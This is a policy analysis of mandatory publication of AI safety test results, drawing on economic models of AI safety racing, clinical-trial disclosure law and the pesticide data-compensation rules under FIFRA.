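Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents takes business from the others. By Tsoy's formulas, if four agencies offer moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), an agency gains twice as much from a small cut in its accident costs as all four gain together, since half of its gain comes from its rivals' profits. It still spends slightly less than would be best for agencies and customers together, but at 0.8 it would spend more than that. Competition also reduces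 profits, and therefore how much an agency can gain by improving, so stronger competition sometimes lowers total safety spending.

The provider may spend too little on safety training because its fees collect only part of the benefit to the agencies. If it collects half, and its training carries over only partly to the agencies' own tasks, it may do about a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. Each agency then pays separately for the remaining work, which the provider could have done once for all of them.

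Tsoy does not consider disclosure. He assumes that agencies already know how much the provider has invested in safety when they bargain with it. Real agencies would have to find out, and would be unlikely to pay a higher fee for safety they could not see. Published results would therefore probably help a provider charge for its safety work and so encourage it to do more, though this is an inference and not one of Tsoy's findings. It applies only to everyday errors, because he explicitly leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.

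### Releasing early or waiting

For catastrophic risks, the timing of a release may matter more than the safety budget. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci analyse the choice between releasing first and waiting to learn from a rival.

Two identical firms each have a model that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its model in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing a model reveals to everyone whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe model after one period. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe model, and all other amounts are relative to that.

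| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a firm's model is unsafe | 0.52, 0.55 or 0.60 |
| L | What the firm must pay if its unsafe model causes a catastrophe | 1 |
| k | Market share that a firm keeps if it released first and its rival enters later | 0.8 |
| ρ | Correlation between the firms' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) | 0.5 |
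| β | Chance that private testing detects an unsafe model | 1 |
| δ | Weight of the second period relative to the first | 1 |

In this first example the tests are perfect, so a firm that waits never releases an unsafe model. A firm that releases early and alone can expect to earn, in the first period,

Es = (1−λ) − λL

which is the chance of a safe model times a profit of 1, minus the chance of an unsafe one times the liability. At the values in the table it is negative, so an early release loses money on average in the first period. The firm accepts that loss because it may gain a larger market share later. That gain is

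Ep = δ(1−λ)(1−λ+ρλ)(k−½)

The middle part, (1−λ)(1−λ+ρλ), is the chance that both models are safe, in which case the firms share the market. The last part is the extra share the first firm keeps by holding 0.8 of the market instead of half.

If the rival waits, a firm deciding whether to release early compares the gain Ep with the whole expected loss. If the rival also releases early, the two firms split the first-period market and each bears half of the expected loss, so releasing early becomes more attractive.

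| λ | Expected loss from releasing early and alone | Half of that loss | Later gain, Ep | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.107 | Both release early |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.098 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.084 | Both wait |

At a 52% risk, each firm expects to earn 0.302 if both wait and 0.282 if both rush. They both rush anyway, because a firm that rushes while the other waits expects 0.369 and leaves its rival with 0.196. When both rush, there is a 64% chance that at least one unsafe model reaches the public, although perfect tests would have stopped it. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 55%, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so fear that the other will rush can start a race that neither wants.

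A smaller advantage for the first firm would stop the race. If the first firm kept 55% of the market instead of 80%, both firms would wait even at a 52% risk. Raising the liability from 1 to 1.5 would have the same effect. A race is more likely when the firms' models are more similar, because if one model is safe the other probably is too, and the firms then expect to compete for the market.

### When tests miss dangers

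Real safety tests miss some problems, so a firm may learn more from a rival's release than from its own tests. The incentive to let the rival release first is strongest when the two models are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), because the rival's experience then shows whether the firm's own model is safe.

Suppose L, k and δ are as before, each model has a 63% chance of being unsafe, and each private test has a 75% chance of detecting an unsafe model. If both firms release early, each expects to earn 0.055. If only one does, the firm that waits expects 0.074, because it learns from its rival's release without risking a catastrophe of its own. The firm that releases early expects only 0.036, less than the 0.047 each expects if both wait. So neither releases early, although the two firms together would expect to earn more if at least one of them did.

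This standoff hurts the companies but may not hurt the public. In the same example, waiting is better for society if an unsafe release does slightly more damage than one period of a safe model is worth to its maker and users combined. A catastrophe would presumably do far more damage. Choi and colleagues call the waiting "insufficient entry", measured against the firms' joint profits. But they also show that society does best if neither firm releases early, provided the damage is large enough and the two periods count about equally.

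The model covers the timing of releases but leaves out how much a firm invests in safety, which Choi and colleagues name as an extension for later work. It also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe AI model without further harm, which is untrue if anyone can download the weights. Developers also have options between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it in the laboratory. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 that was meant to reveal risks before wider use. A restricted release gives up some of the first-mover advantage in exchange for information.

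### What publication would change in the model

Choi and colleagues' model assumes that each firm's test results are private and includes no disclosure rule, so everything in this section about the effect of publication is an inference from that model.

Publication would most obviously affect β, the chance that testing detects an unsafe model. A firm that can read its rivals' plans and logs can copy their best tests and avoid their mistakes. Whether that reduces the harm from competition depends on how good the tests already were. The next table again uses identical risks, with a 60% chance that the models are unsafe. Each firm expects 0.100 if both release early, 0.120 if it releases alone, and 0.080 if it waits while the other releases.

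| Chance that a test detects an unsafe model | Expected payoff to each firm if both wait | What the firms do | What would earn them most together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.069 | Both release early | Releasing early |
| 85% | 0.117 | Both release early | Both waiting |
| 95% | 0.171 | Both release early, or both wait | Both waiting |

With poor tests, the firms rush, and they would not be better off if both waited. With somewhat better tests, the two would do better together by waiting, but a firm can still do slightly better by going first, which creates a race to the bottom. With very good tests, they may stop racing. This pattern underlies Choi and colleagues' finding that more precise testing mostly has a non-monotonic effect, meaning that it can first increase the distortion from competition and then reduce it.

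In the cases the paper analyses in detail, better testing never makes a firm keener to release early, so the finding is not a warning that better tests cause reckless releases. The firms behave identically in the first two rows of the table, and the difference is how much they lose by rushing.

Publishing results as well as methods would also let each firm use the other's findings. If both models share the same flaw and the firms' tests are independent, two tests that each catch 75% of unsafe models together catch about 94%. At a 60% risk, each firm would then expect 0.181 from waiting, provided both waited and published. That is more than the 0.120 it could get by going first, so the firms in the top row of the table could now settle on waiting, though they might still rush if each expected the other to. If both had copied the same published test, the second firm's test would add much less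 because it would tend to miss the same flaws.

In the model, testing is free and happens whenever a firm waits. If testing cost money, a firm that can read its rival's results might skip its own tests, as in the four-firm example earlier, and a duty to publish could then lower β instead of raising it. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) finds that it is sometimes efficient for a regulator to bear the whole burden of investigating harm, because a firm that investigates early takes resources away from innovation. The paper models only one firm, but the argument is, if anything, stronger when several firms each hope another will pay for testing.

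Publication could also reduce the first firm's advantage in the model, which comes partly from having a product that has already proved safe in use. A latecomer with a credible public test record might win customers more easily, which would give firms less reason to rush. But companies that read the same logs and adopt the same safeguards may develop the same weaknesses, making their risks more closely correlated. In the model, closer correlation makes a race more likely when the first-mover advantage is large, and generally makes firms wait for each other when it is small.

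Finally, the model assumes that everyone learns at once whether a released AI system was safe. In practice, a rival may not hear of a failure unless victims or journalists report it, because incident reports to the three states are confidential. Publishing those reports would give firms more to gain by waiting for a rival to release first.

### Knowing how close a rival is

A firm can also learn from test results where it stands in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

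Suppose two teams are competing, and each team's performance is its capability minus its spending on safety. The chance of disaster falls steadily from 100% with no safety spending to zero with 1 unit. The team with the better performance always wins, and each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If one team has a capability of 1.5, the other has 1.2, and both know it, the weaker team can drop all precautions and perform at 1.2. The leader can then spend only 0.3 on safety without falling behind, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the weaker team had a capability of 0.6, the leader could spend 0.9, and the risk would be 10%.

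Averaged over many possible races, with capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is about 42% when both teams' capabilities are public and 33% when each team knows only its own. It is zero when neither team knows either capability, because then a small cut in safety is never worth the risk.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. They model states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, and define a race's "decisiveness" as how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. When decisiveness is low (1 on their scale), a lead of half a unit wins 62% of the time. When it is high (10), the same lead wins more than 99% of the time.

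When capabilities become public, rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of reduced competition only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities leads to less risk than private knowledge, because cutting safety does less to improve a rival's chance of winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result therefore depends heavily on their assumption that even the smallest lead is enough to win.

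Rivals' behaviour also depends on how hostile they are to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rivalry between states, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a wide gap between rivals lowers risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Companies that sell similar models are probably closer to the low-hostility case than states on the brink of war, since a firm that comes second can still sell its product and its staff can still use the winner's.

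*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simulated race and chose between safe and unsafe development. The experimenters varied the maximum risk to the player across three groups, and tested whether unsafe choices depended on that risk, on the players' own attitude to risk, or on their position in the race. The main finding was that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. The players were volunteers in a simplified game, and executives also have lawyers and customers to consider, but the result suggests that publishing a ranking could make the firms at the bottom of it more reckless.

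Some test data reveal much more about a firm's position than others. Larkfield's break-in results measure how capable its model is as well as how dangerous. Its results on whether users can get past the safeguards reveal much less about its lead. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it themselves, so a summary published on release, as California requires, gives them little new information about its capability. The models of racing between companies are therefore more relevant to a duty to publish tests of unreleased AI models.

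Mandatory publication would also help a firm that agrees to slow development check whether its rivals are doing the same, a benefit that these models leave out. Several heads of AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an agreement of this kind between rivals who can see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more tempting. Published test results could therefore make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, even though they could make an unrestrained race more dangerous.

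### Racing to invest first

In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) ask whether making competitors disclose bad news improves outcomes. In their model, several firms are considering the same risky project, and the first to invest takes the whole reward. While they wait, each may discover a flaw that shows the project is worthless. The longer nobody finds one, the more confident the firms become.

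Suppose a project costs 80 and returns 100 if it is sound and nothing otherwise, and the chance that it is sound starts at 50%. A firm can expect to break even once that chance reaches 80%. Competition pushes firms to invest at that point, because a firm that waited for more certainty would lose the project to a rival. If firms must disclose any flaw they find, each can learn from everyone's tests, so it reaches 80% and invests sooner, but the chance that the project is bad is still 20%.

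Secrecy slows the firms down because a rival that has not yet invested may have found a flaw and quietly dropped out, so each firm has reason to be suspicious of a project that nobody else has taken. But when the firms are identical and only one can win, the project is worth nothing on average to whoever invests, with or without disclosure. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that disclosure makes no difference to welfare in this case. If the same were true of AI, publication would bring releases forward without making each one any safer.

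The result changes when the reward is less concentrated and a firm also gains something from a rival's success. Some disclosure then improves welfare, but too much reduces it, and the best amount falls as competition becomes more severe. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend dealing with winner-take-all competition before promoting transparency. They also find that a firm known to disclose less gains an advantage in the race. This helps explain why firms will not disclose voluntarily and may be an argument for requiring all of them to disclose at once. Yet in their model, welfare is highest when the firms differ most in how much they disclose, and policies that push all of them towards openness can backfire when competition is severe.

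This is the most direct theoretical objection to a uniform duty to publish, but its welfare measure counts only effects on the firms. A public that bears most of the damage from a bad release would care more about catching flaws and less about the profits that firms lose by competing. The model also assumes that looking for flaws is free and that a published flaw ends the project for everybody. AI firms can often fix a flaw, and a flaw in one firm's model may not exist in another's.

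### Which effect is likely to be strongest

Competition for customers should raise safety spending most for errors that would harm the customers themselves, such as leaked records or bad advice, and only if customers can compare the published results. It will do much less to prevent catastrophic misuse unless liability or regulation makes someone in the market pay for harm to outsiders.

For those larger risks, publication's effect on when firms release their models probably matters more. Firms will tend to wait for one another when their models share the same weaknesses, their own tests are poor, and the first to release gains little. Publication would then help mainly by giving them some of the information they would otherwise get from a rival's accident. When the first to release keeps most of the market, firms will tend to rush, and only much better tests or a smaller reward for going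 first is likely to slow them down.

Knowledge of rivals' positions becomes the main danger when the leading companies are nearly level and a small lead decides who wins. These conditions do not fit a market in which several companies sell comparable models well, but that could change. Choi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the company with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster, so a small lead grows into dominance. If developers come to believe this is happening, publishing the capabilities of unreleased models would be much riskier than publishing test results for models already on sale, unless they had also agreed to slow down and needed the results to check on each other.

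## What happened when drug companies had to publish their trials

Since 2007, American drug companies have had to publish the results of many of their clinical trials, which competitors can read for free. This is the closest measured case to how an AI law would affect rival developers. Economists who compared trials before and after the rules changed found that companies dropped more projects, started fewer, and later ran their trials more slowly. They have not determined whether patients benefited.

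### What companies must register and report

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before approval. Phase 1 checks its safety in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 tests whether it works in several hundred patients, and phase 3 tries to confirm this in up to 3,000. About 10% of drugs that enter trials reach the market, according to the working paper *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues.

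In 1997 Congress first required companies to register some trials, and the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. An entry describes a trial's purpose, its design and which patients can enroll. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered at the start. New registrations rose from about 30 a week to 220.

Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 extended registration to most trials from phase 2 onwards and required companies to report results. A company must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must post summary results within a year of completing the trial, though in some cases it can take up to two more years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine companies $10,000 a day for reporting late, and the government can withhold research grants.

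The 2007 Act left a large gap because it did not require companies to report results from trials of drugs that the FDA never approved. A company that abandoned a drug after a bad trial could keep the result to itself. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, since a developer does not have to publish a results summary for a model it never releases.

A regulation known as the Final Rule closed the gap for trials completed from 18 January 2017. It also requires companies to specify how and when they will measure each outcome, to report deaths and side effects in more detail, and to submit the full trial protocol and the plan for analysing the data. Drug companies therefore have to publish a test plan and a results summary with prescribed contents, but not each patient's records, so even this law does not require a complete test log.

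Registration seems to have reduced selective reporting. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that large trials were more likely to show no effect after registration began in the early 2000s. Researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance have less freedom to switch to a more favorable one later.

### Fines that nobody collected

The FDA sent its first notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the Act. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* reports that the FDA had sent four notices, although nearly 15,000 organisations had run trials that ended since January 2018. The agency had collected no fines, though it could have imposed at least $37.43 billion. These figures are several years old.

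Many organisations missed the deadline. A 2012 article in the medical journal *BMJ* found that about 22% of trials completed in 2009 had reported results as required. The FDA objected that the article counted trials the law did not cover. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) says that for industry trials alone, the article put timely reporting at 40%, while an unofficial government analysis put it at 52%. *Science* reported in 2020 that organisations had filed results on time for fewer than half of 4,700 trials completed in 2018 and 2019, and had filed no results for 31.6%.

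Companies reported more after the Final Rule, even though the FDA had yet to threaten anyone with a fine. Cunningham and colleagues compared industry's phase 2 trials completed in 2010–2016 with those completed in 2017–2019. The share of successful trials with public results within two years rose from 85% to 92%. For unsuccessful trials, which here include inconclusive ones and those that ended early, it rose from 60% to 75%. Many of the extra reports appeared at or just after the one-year deadline, so companies were evidently responding to the rule. A clear deadline and a wider scope apparently increased reporting without fines, but a quarter of the unsuccessful trials still had no public results after two years.

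### Competition and secrecy

Companies also report less when competition is strong. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) examined phase 2 and 3 trials that started in 2007 or later and finished by 2019, and found that only about 30% had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov within two years. Cunningham and colleagues report much higher rates, probably because they count results made public anywhere and include only trials with an American site.

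Disease markets with many competitors might differ from those with few in other ways, so Kao looked at what happened when the FDA approved an important new drug from a competitor. Companies cannot predict the exact date of an approval, so a change in reporting after one is probably a response to the added competition. Kao compared the affected trials with trials for diseases without such an approval. A rival's approval made companies 13% less likely to report, equivalent to a fall from 30% to about 26%. In a separate comparison, competition reduced reporting more for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones, which suggests that companies had commercial motives for not reporting.

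Kao estimates that without this effect companies would have published results from another 1,374 trials, which had cost more than $20 billion. In competitive markets companies were also less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. Both rivals and doctors learn less from trials without these precautions.

According to Kao, Merck had trial evidence linking its painkiller Vioxx to a higher risk of heart attacks years before it withdrew the drug in 2004. Merck withheld the findings because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Celebrex, a competing drug from Pfizer. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer halted its existing Celebrex trials and turned to studying Celebrex's safety, which it could have done earlier if it had seen Merck's results.

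Researchers in the Netherlands and Britain found that companies facing more competition disclosed sooner, by 47 days for each standard deviation increase in competition, according to Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025). Kao, however, had found longer delays, even among trials that did report. The two studies conflict on timing, though they may measure competition differently.

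The Dutch and British researchers also found that companies under intense competition changed their stated objectives more, even after a trial had ended. Some added new main outcomes, and others altered the timing or method of measurement. These companies also cited scientific papers with a more positive tone. ClinicalTrials.gov records changes to each entry, so outsiders can detect changed objectives. A registry of AI test plans would need the same feature, or Larkfield could change its 40 tasks to 38 without outsiders knowing.

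### Learning from a rival's failure

When a company abandons a drug, its rivals have one fewer competitor, but they also learn that the approach may not work. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) measures which effect is larger. It follows phase 2 projects from 1997 to 2014 and estimates how much more likely a company was to drop its own project after a rival abandoned one, allowing for the usual rate at which projects end.

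| Drug that the rival abandoned | Chance that a company then drops its own project |
|---|---|
| Same technology, same disease | More than doubles |
| Same technology, different disease | Rises 18% |
| Different technology, same disease | No change on average |

When a rival's drug failed, the lesson about its technology usually outweighed the benefit of having one fewer rival. The failure of a different technology for the same disease encouraged other companies to continue only where few companies were competing. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have run phase 2 trials for another 1,683 quarter-years, an increase of 3.7%. He credits it with redirecting more than $2 billion in research spending.

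Two similar drugs can also fail separately for the same reason, which would make it look as if one company had learned from the other's failure. Krieger repeated the analysis on projects less likely to have been failing already, and the results held up. His study covers news that a rival has given up, regardless of how that news got out, so it shows how companies use such information but doesn't measure what a legal duty to publish adds.

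Hsu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the duty itself. Before 2007, companies could generally find out that a rival had started or stopped a trial, but not the full details of its design and results. The researchers tracked 6,537 industry projects at 1,056 companies between 2002 and 2012. They counted a project as suspended if the company announced this or reported no progress for four or five years, depending on the phase. The yearly suspension rate was 9 percentage points higher after the Act, or 4.7 points higher when adjusted for differences between companies, diseases and projects.

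A financial crisis began at about the same time, so the researchers needed a comparison group. They used the journals' earlier registration rule, which had given university researchers a strong reason to disclose their trials. Before the Act, companies could already read many results on diseases that universities studied heavily, so the Act made much more of a difference for diseases that only companies studied.

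Suspensions rose more where companies ran a larger share of the trials. A share 20 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 4.9% rise in the suspension rate, which would take it from the average of 11% a year to about 11.5%. It was also associated with 6.5% fewer new phase 2 and 3 projects. These effects are modest, and much smaller than the before-and-after figures.

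Before the Act, a company was less likely to suspend a project after its rivals had suspended theirs, perhaps because it expected less competition, but after the Act it was more likely to do so. The change appeared among companies with few recent successes, which responded mainly to failures at more successful rivals. Companies short of money also suspended more projects, perhaps because they could least afford to continue doubtful ones.

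The gap in the 2007 Act casts some doubt on this explanation. Until 2017, the Act did not cover drugs that never won approval, and most failed drugs never do. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as requiring companies to publish failures as well as successes. Companies may have posted some results for unapproved drugs anyway, and the Act did cover failed attempts to use an approved drug for another disease. Even so, rivals probably had fewer published failures to learn from than Hsu and colleagues assume.

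### Slower trials after 2017

The Final Rule is a better test in that respect because it also covered the abandoned drugs. Cunningham and colleagues found that industry trials slowed after it took effect.

| Industry trials | Before 2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed within a year by another trial of the same drug | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
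| Active sites two years into a phase 2 cancer trial | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

A site is a hospital or other place that recruits and treats patients for a trial. Opening more sites costs money but produces results sooner, so the fall suggests companies were investing more slowly in trials already under way.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies were waiting to see their rivals' results, as the theory of free-riding on other firms' tests predicts. Krieger had described drug development as a race in which companies had very little incentive to wait, but his data end before the Final Rule.

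The before-and-after figures alone cannot establish the cause of the slowdown. Trials may have become more expensive or more complicated. The slowdown had also begun in 2015 and 2016, after the government announced the rule but before it took effect, so companies might have been preparing for the rule, or something else might have been slowing them down. The pandemic is a less likely explanation, since the pattern remained when data from after March 2020 were excluded.

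Trials run by universities and other non-industry organisations slowed down little or not at all, even though their two-year reporting rate rose from about 20% to about 60%, a much bigger change than in industry. If the paperwork had caused the delays in industry trials, it should have delayed these too. Universities have less reason to worry about a competing product, which fits the idea that companies slowed down for strategic reasons.

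The best evidence that companies waited to learn from other trials comes from results that were due but not yet public. For each cancer trial, the researchers counted related trials that had finished without reporting. After 2017, companies with more of these results pending finished their own trials more slowly and used fewer sites. The paper estimates that a trial with twice as many pending results was roughly a fifth less likely to finish in a given month. Pending results had no clear effect before 2017.

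Companies also responded to published results by starting more phase 2 trials after drugs that worked the same way as their own succeeded, and fewer after such drugs failed. They did the opposite when the drugs treated the same kind of illness, presumably because a rival's success left less of the market to win.

### Were the drugs safer?

Doctors, patients and others can tell the FDA about side effects of drugs on the market. Hsu and colleagues found that drugs whose trials began after the 2007 Act drew 49% fewer reports of serious harm each year, or about 89 fewer per drug, than drugs whose trials began earlier. They think companies were quicker to abandon unpromising drugs once they could learn from others' trials.

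The comparison adjusts for how long a drug has been on sale, but not for how many people take it. The data end in 2017, so a drug that started trials after the Act had to be approved fairly quickly to be included. Such drugs may well have had fewer patients, which would mean fewer reports even if each patient faced the same risk.

In *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results*, Bourveau, Capkun and Wang report an apparently opposite result. Companies affected by the Act had more reports of side effects and faulty products afterwards, and recalled more drugs and medical devices. The increase was larger at companies where the gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares narrowed more, a sign that investors had become better informed about them.

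Both findings could be true. Doctors may learn from published results which side effects to look for, and so report more problems with drugs already on sale, while later drugs become safer. In that case, more reports and recalls would mean the FDA was finding dangers it had previously missed. The Act also imposed other requirements for assessing drug safety, which may have produced some of the reports.

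The effect on disease is harder still to measure. Hsu and colleagues compared the World Health Organization's 2000 and 2016 estimates for 20 leading causes of lost healthy life worldwide. The years of healthy life lost fell by 8.27% for diseases where growth in drug projects held up better after the Act, but rose by 4.21% for those where growth slowed more. If the second group had seen the same fall as the first, people would have lost 7.6 million fewer years of healthy life.

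Hsu and colleagues also found an apparent benefit using the same method. Years lost to disease fell by 8.76%, or 10.2 million years, for the causes where growth in reports of serious drug harms slowed most, and rose by 5.85% for the others. But the comparison covers only 20 causes at two dates, so much besides the Act could explain either change, including vaccination and ageing populations. Drugs usually take years to develop, so few of the projects that companies dropped after 2007 could have had much effect by 2016. Hsu and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare to future research.

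When a company abandons a drug project, it may avoid waste or lose a useful treatment. If 10% of drugs succeed, a hundred projects stopped at random would include about ten useful drugs and ninety that would have used up money and volunteers and then failed. Companies that have read their rivals' results should do better than random at choosing which projects to stop. Hsu and colleagues found that after the Act, companies' spending followed the stock market's valuation of their opportunities more closely, which they interpret as better-informed investment. But a company that abandons a drug because a similar one failed never finds out whether its own would have worked.

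### What carries over to AI

These studies all counted research projects rather than measuring how much companies spent on safety. A drug trial tests whether a product works as well as whether it is safe, and a company that suspends one may be protecting patients, saving money, or both. The number of trial sites is a closer measure of testing effort. It fell after 2017, but Cunningham and colleagues have it only for cancer trials.

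The FDA will not approve a drug without trials, so a company that dislikes publishing its results can delay a trial or drop the product, but it cannot sell the drug untested. An American AI developer can skip many tests and still release its model. So although drug companies kept running trials when they had to publish the results, the drug studies provide little evidence about whether a similar duty would make AI developers test less.

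Drug trials are also much easier to compare than AI tests. Two companies that test similar drugs for the same disease will usually measure similar outcomes in similar patients, and a regulator examines their methods. If a rival read that Larkfield's model had solved six break-in tasks, it would first have to work out how hard the tasks were. Krieger's results suggest that AI developers would learn most from tests of models built like their own. Many leading models share broad methods, but companies keep much of the detail secret, so a rival may not know how similar the tested model is to its own.

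A drug company usually cannot remove a harmful side effect from a molecule, so it often has to abandon a drug that fails a test. An AI developer can often repair its model, so published failures in AI might lead to more repairs instead of more cancelled projects. The drug studies offer no direct evidence on this, because they did not cover companies repairing a product and testing it again.

Delay may also do less harm with AI than with drugs. In Cunningham and colleagues' theoretical model, full disclosure can be worse for society than partial disclosure because patients get useful drugs later. The model leaves out harm to the public from a product released too soon. For a frontier AI system, that harm could outweigh the harm from waiting.

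The drug rules are more directly useful as a guide to drafting. They allow a year for reporting results, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, so an AI law would need a much shorter deadline. The law should also cover models that a company tests and then abandons or keeps for internal use. The 2007 Act exempted the equivalent drugs, and Congress and the regulators took ten years to make companies publish those results.

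## Making rivals pay for the test data they use

Drug companies can read a rival's published trial results for free and act on them as they like. American pesticide makers can also read much of a rival's safety data, but they usually have to pay if they rely on those data to get their own product approved. Lawyers call this duty data compensation. Congress introduced it for pesticides in 1972 and overhauled it in 1978 after the first version failed. The rules are in the U.S. Congress's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (1947), or FIFRA, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers.

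### How the pesticide scheme works

With a few exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA has registered it. To register a new active ingredient (the chemical that kills the pest), a company must submit studies of the ingredient's effects on health and the environment. *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations*, a 1986 law-journal note, cites an estimate that such data cost $5 million to $7 million per pesticide in the 1970s.

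The company then gets ten years of exclusive use, during which nobody may rely on its data without its permission. Rivals may rely on data outside that protection, such as studies EPA later demands on an older pesticide, but they must offer to pay for the first fifteen years after the company submits it. Exclusive use runs from the date of registration, while the right to payment runs from the date of submission. If a company submits its studies in 2026 and EPA registers the product in 2028, exclusive use lasts until 2038 and the right to payment until 2041. After that, anyone can rely on the studies for free.

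A rival that wants to sell the same chemical can run its own studies or cite the existing ones. If it cites them, it must offer to pay the owner and certify to EPA that it has done so. If the two sides cannot agree within 90 days, either can ask a federal mediation service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision is final unless there was fraud or other misconduct. EPA does not delay the registration during the dispute, but under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, EPA must cancel the registration of a rival that refuses to negotiate, arbitrate or pay. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. The law firm Taft's *Think Before You Cite* warns applicants that they may not know how much the owner will demand until after they have cited the data.

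EPA must make the data supporting a pesticide's registration public within 30 days of registering it, even if these periods have not ended. Protected details, such as manufacturing processes, are exempt. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania explained that the law allows EPA to disclose the aims, methods and results of tests, but bars it from giving them to foreign or multinational pesticide producers without the owner's consent. A domestic competitor can therefore study the data, but gains no right to use them in its own application.

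EPA can tell when a company relies on a rival's data because the company has to list who owns the data. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021), the agency has posted these lists online since April 2021, along with the certificates in which companies promise to pay. The public copies leave out the study titles but name the companies that submitted the studies. An owner that finds its data in an application without an offer of payment can petition EPA to cancel the registration.

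Congress has kept the ten- and fifteen-year periods since 1978. Its main change to data rights, in 1996, rewarded companies for studying "minor uses", mostly treatments for crops grown on a small scale. A company can get an extra year of exclusive use for every three minor uses it adds, up to three years, if it can show a need such as a shortage of effective alternatives. Studies solely for a new minor use of an older pesticide can also get ten years of exclusive use.

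Companies that buy a registered pesticide and mix it into a finished product do not have to cite or pay for the safety data on that pesticide. The producer can recover the cost of the data in its price. An AI scheme would need a similar exemption for businesses that build products on a developer's model. Otherwise those businesses would pay for the same tests twice, once in the price of the model and once in compensation for the data.

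### Who sets the price

Under the 1972 law, EPA settled disputes over what rivals owed for using a company's data, but the company could bar that use if the data counted as trade secrets. Companies claimed this protection for their safety studies, and the resulting lawsuits nearly halted new registrations. In 1978 Congress made clear that the protection did not cover safety data and assigned the price disputes to arbitrators.

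Thirteen large pesticide developers then challenged the arbitration rules. They argued that Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure, barred Congress from leaving such disputes to arbitrators with so little court review. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985). It held that Congress could choose binding arbitration with limited review because the right to payment was closely tied to a federal programme protecting public health. A company that applied to rely on a rival's data had also agreed to arbitration in its application. The Court left open whether the law was too vague about how arbitrators should set the price.

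A federal AI law could probably use arbitrators in the same way if developers needed a licence and agreed to arbitration when they applied for one. Without a licensing requirement, Congress would be forcing a developer that had never applied for anything to pay whatever an arbitrator decided, and the 1985 ruling would offer much less support for that.

FIFRA does not specify whether a rival should pay a share of the studies' cost or of the profit they make possible. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coil, 1986) describes the first award under the 1978 rules, and that award included both. Stauffer Chemical had invented a corn weedkiller called butylate, and its patent had expired. PPG Industries relied on Stauffer's studies to register its own butylate. In 1983 the arbitrators put the cost of the relevant studies at $2.93 million, after excluding duplicates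 and most of the older data, and ordered PPG to pay half, $1.465 million.

The arbitrators also found that using Stauffer's data had let PPG start selling about five years sooner, so they awarded Stauffer 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, for every pound of butylate PPG sold over the next ten years. Coil calculates from the arbitrators' sales forecast that this would come to about $14 million. The two payments together were more than five times what the studies had cost, but Stauffer claimed the award was some $50 million too low. PPG asked a federal court to set the award aside, and the case was unresolved when Coil wrote.

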